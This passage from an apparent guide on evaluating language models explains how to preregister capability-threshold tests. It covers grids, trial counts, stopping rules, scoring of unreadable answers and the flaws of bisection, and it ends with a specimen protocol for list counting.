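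This can happen without bad faith. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that most criteria for judging language models are written in ordinary language, which makes them easy to reword after an inconvenient result. A phrase like "the longest length at which the model remains reliable" already fits both rules without rewording.

### What to fix, and why

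The grid of sizes to test should be fixed first, because both thresholds depend on it. In Qwen's list counting, at a bar of 0.80, an evaluator who tested only the odd lengths would report 7 under either rule. One who tested only the even lengths would report 10 under the unbroken-pass rule and 14 under the largest-pass rule. A grid with regular steps can hide a regular pattern, so it should include some neighboring sizes.

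The evaluator should choose the number of trials per size based on the error rates they will accept. In ICH E9, the FDA asks for this calculation in a clinical trial's protocol, along with its assumptions and a check of how much the result changes if they are wrong. By convention, the chance of a false positive is at most 5% and the chance of missing a real effect is 10% to 20%. For a threshold, the evaluator has to pick a success rate that should count as good, such as 0.9, and calculate how many trials per size a model with that rate needs in order to pass at every size.

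The evaluator should draw the tasks at random and use separate tasks for adjusting the prompt and for measuring the result. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With 30 questions per size, that would leave only six to nine for the final evaluation. If a program generates the tasks, the evaluator can avoid this shortage by reserving separate random seeds for tuning, the main run and retests. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, similarly set aside three training runs and left their results unexamined until a planned replication.

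Stating the bar as a count, such as "24 or more out of 30", also makes clear whether a score exactly at the bar passes. The bar should come from the intended use, not from earlier results for the same model.

The plan should specify the rule for gaps, which can be the unbroken-pass rule, the largest-pass rule or a variant that allows a failure. It should also specify how passes above the threshold will be reported. Listing them takes almost no work, and it keeps readers from assuming that the model fails at every size above an unbroken-pass threshold.

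The plan should set a rule for when to retest that doesn't depend on whether the evaluator likes the result. For example, it could require new trials at every gap and at the largest passing size. It should also state how many trials to run and whether to replace the old results, pool them with the new ones, or report the two separately.

A stopping rule has to cover both sizes and trials. Stopping at the first failed size saves work and suits the unbroken-pass rule, but it cannot reveal a gap. Adding trials until a size passes is worse. At a bar of 60%, a size with a true success rate of 40% passes about 17% of the time in ten planned trials. If the evaluator runs five trials and adds five more only when the first five fall below the bar, the same size passes about 35% of the time.

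Answers that the scoring program can't read need particular care. Verma scored one fixed set of 1,319 answers to school math problems with three different programs for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. At a bar of 60%, the choice of program would decide whether the model passed. Answers can also be cut off. With a limit of 256 tokens per answer, the same model hit the limit on 59% of the problems and scored 51.55%, compared with 93.18% at 1,024 tokens. Larger tasks often need longer answers, so a limit that works at small sizes can create a false threshold at larger ones. Verma recommends raising the limit on separate items until almost no answers hit it, and having a person check a sample of right, wrong and unreadable answers.

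How to count the remaining unreadable answers depends on the claim. For a claim of reliable use, they should count as failures, because an unusable answer helps a customer no more than a wrong one. For a claim that a dangerous ability is absent, counting them as failures could hide a success, so somebody should read them. *Natural Ungrokking* labels predictions that its tests could not judge "unscoreable" and never counts them as passes or failures. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of a language model, fixed one main way of reading the answers and reported a stricter reading beside it.

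The plan should also specify how to report a result in which no size fails, normally as "at least" the largest size tested, and whether the evaluator may then add larger sizes. Adding them is safe under the unbroken-pass rule with a 5% test at each size, if the evaluator continues upward with new trials and stops at the first failure. Under the largest-pass rule, every added size is another chance for a false pass.

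### Why bisection is unsafe

Bisection, the binary search described earlier, repeatedly tests the midpoint between a size that passes and a larger one that fails. On the twelve-size record it gave 5 or 8, depending on how the evaluator rounded midpoints. The choice of starting sizes can also change the result.

Suppose that every size above 12 also fails. Three evaluators each start with the pass at size 1 and round midpoints down. They differ only in which larger size they choose as the starting failure:

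| Starting failure | Sizes tested, in order | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 fails, 3 passes, 4 passes, 5 passes | 5 |
| 16 | 8 passes, 12 fails, 10 fails, 9 fails | 8 |
| 22 | 11 passes, 16 fails, 13 fails, 12 fails | 11 |

Any two of the three evaluators would agree about every size they had both tested, yet the three report 5, 8 and 11. None of them has seen a gap, and bisection can never show one, because it tests only larger sizes after a pass and only smaller ones after a failure. An orderly record from a bisection is therefore no evidence that the curve only falls.

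Mudarisov and colleagues guarded against this when they searched for the smallest number of tokens that a model needs to keep. After bisection found a passing number with a failing one directly below it, they tested the two or three numbers just below the pass and accepted the smallest that passed. In a second experiment, with texts of different lengths, they checked three numbers on either side.

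They acknowledge that accuracy loss may not change steadily with the number of tokens, but they leave open what happens at the smaller numbers they didn't test. For example, their estimate for Gemma-7B at a 1% tolerance is 283 tokens on one set of texts, but the search skipped most of the 282 smaller numbers.

Checking three sizes on either side of the stopping point would have exposed a gap in all three searches in the table. The evaluator who stopped at 5 would have found passes at 7 and 8, the one who stopped at 8 would have found a pass at 11, and the one who stopped at 11 would have found failures at 9 and 10. This check could still miss a dip further away. When a grid has only six sizes, as RULER's does, testing all of them is simpler and safer.

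### Preregistration and analysis plans

Preregistering an evaluation means writing down the plan, with a date that others can verify, before collecting the data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an AI evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the third phase, the evaluator files the plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. The evaluator later adds the final report and an explanation of every deviation from the plan.

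The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice and counts a draft of the report as part of it. A draft is especially useful for thresholds, because the evaluator leaves a blank for the number but has to write the sentence around it while they can still choose either rule.

An evaluator could still run the test in private, choose the plan that gives the result they want, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevents this by registering a plan for models that don't exist yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and, on March 25, 2026, registered the datasets, the settings, and the rules for reading and excluding answers. They then applied the plan to six models released later. The first, Grok 4.20, was the confirmatory test, and the other five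 were exploratory follow-ups. This approach suits capability evaluations because evaluators often run the same test on each new model.

Clinical trials have used fixed analysis plans for decades. Under ICH E9, the protocol describes the main analysis and the handling of foreseeable problems before the trial begins. A more detailed statistical analysis plan can follow, but the statisticians must finish it before they learn which patients received which treatment, and they must record the dates of both events. Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

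The statisticians may look at the data before that point and use what they see to improve the plan, as long as they don't know who received which treatment. An AI evaluator could similarly have a colleague inspect the raw answers, without seeing the sizes or the correct answers, and repair the extraction program before anyone calculates a success rate.

The main objection to fixed plans is that they suit exploratory work poorly. When nobody knows what a success curve looks like, the evaluator can't choose a sensible grid or predict where a dip might be, and following a bad plan to the end wastes trials. Under the FDA guideline, early drug trials may change course as results come in, but they can't serve as the formal proof that a drug works. Carro and colleagues likewise allow evaluators to depart from the plan and explore the data if they say so.

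A practical way to establish a threshold is to explore on one set of tasks, fix the plan, and then confirm the result on new tasks. A program can generate new tasks cheaply, but if experts have to write each question, there may be no money for a second set. The evaluator should then call the threshold exploratory.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study that compares how different AI models represent data, uses labels that would work here too. It calls an analysis exploratory if the researchers fixed no decision rule in advance or the plan labels it exploratory, and post hoc if they wrote the statement being tested after seeing the result. If a plan had named the unbroken-pass rule for the twelve-size record, 5 would be the confirmatory threshold, and the remark that the model recovers at sizes 7 and 8 would be post hoc, though it could still be true and worth testing.

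Researchers also sometimes fail to carry out parts of their plans. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, compares each registered analysis with the one its researchers ran. The plan required a structured evaluation of all 3,600 answers in the main run, but only 245 received one. The paper also lists a registered check that never took place.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* is much stricter. Its plan for the fourth study makes every claim "descriptive only" if any deviation is recorded, and one was. For a threshold evaluation, it seems more reasonable to downgrade only the claims that the deviation could have affected, since changing the passing bar late does far more damage than changing the graphics card. Either way, the original plan should stay unchanged. The researchers who tested physics literacy keep their plan under version control and don't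 edit it even if they later find a mistake.

### A specimen protocol

The protocol below is for list counting and a claim of reliable use, and it takes 2,600 trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.90 at every length passes all 13 lengths about 88% of the time. At a true rate of 0.88, this falls to 33%, so an evaluator who wants to recognize such a model needs more trials.

| Item | Decision |
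|---|---|
| Claim | The model counts lists of common English words correctly more than 80% of the time at every tested length up to the threshold. |
| Grid | Every length from 3 to 15 items, with none added or dropped later. |
| Trials | 200 different lists at each length, with one answer per list. |
| Tasks | A published program draws the words at random, with separate seeds for prompt tuning, the main run and retests. |
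| Bar and ties | 170 or more correct answers out of 200 is a pass, and 169 is a failure. This is a 5% test of the 80% bar. |
| Gaps | The threshold is the largest length that passes along with every shorter length. The report lists any longer lengths that pass. |
| Retests | Every gap gets 200 new lists. The results appear beside the original ones and don't change the threshold. |
| Stopping | The evaluator runs all 13 lengths in full, whatever the results. |
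| Unreadable answers | An answer that is cut off or contains no number is wrong. The evaluator repeats a call that fails for technical reasons up to three times with the same list, then counts it as wrong. |
| Wording | If every length passes, the threshold is "at least 15". If length 3 fails, it is "below 3". |
| Deviations | The evaluator records each change with its date and reason, and leaves this plan unedited. |
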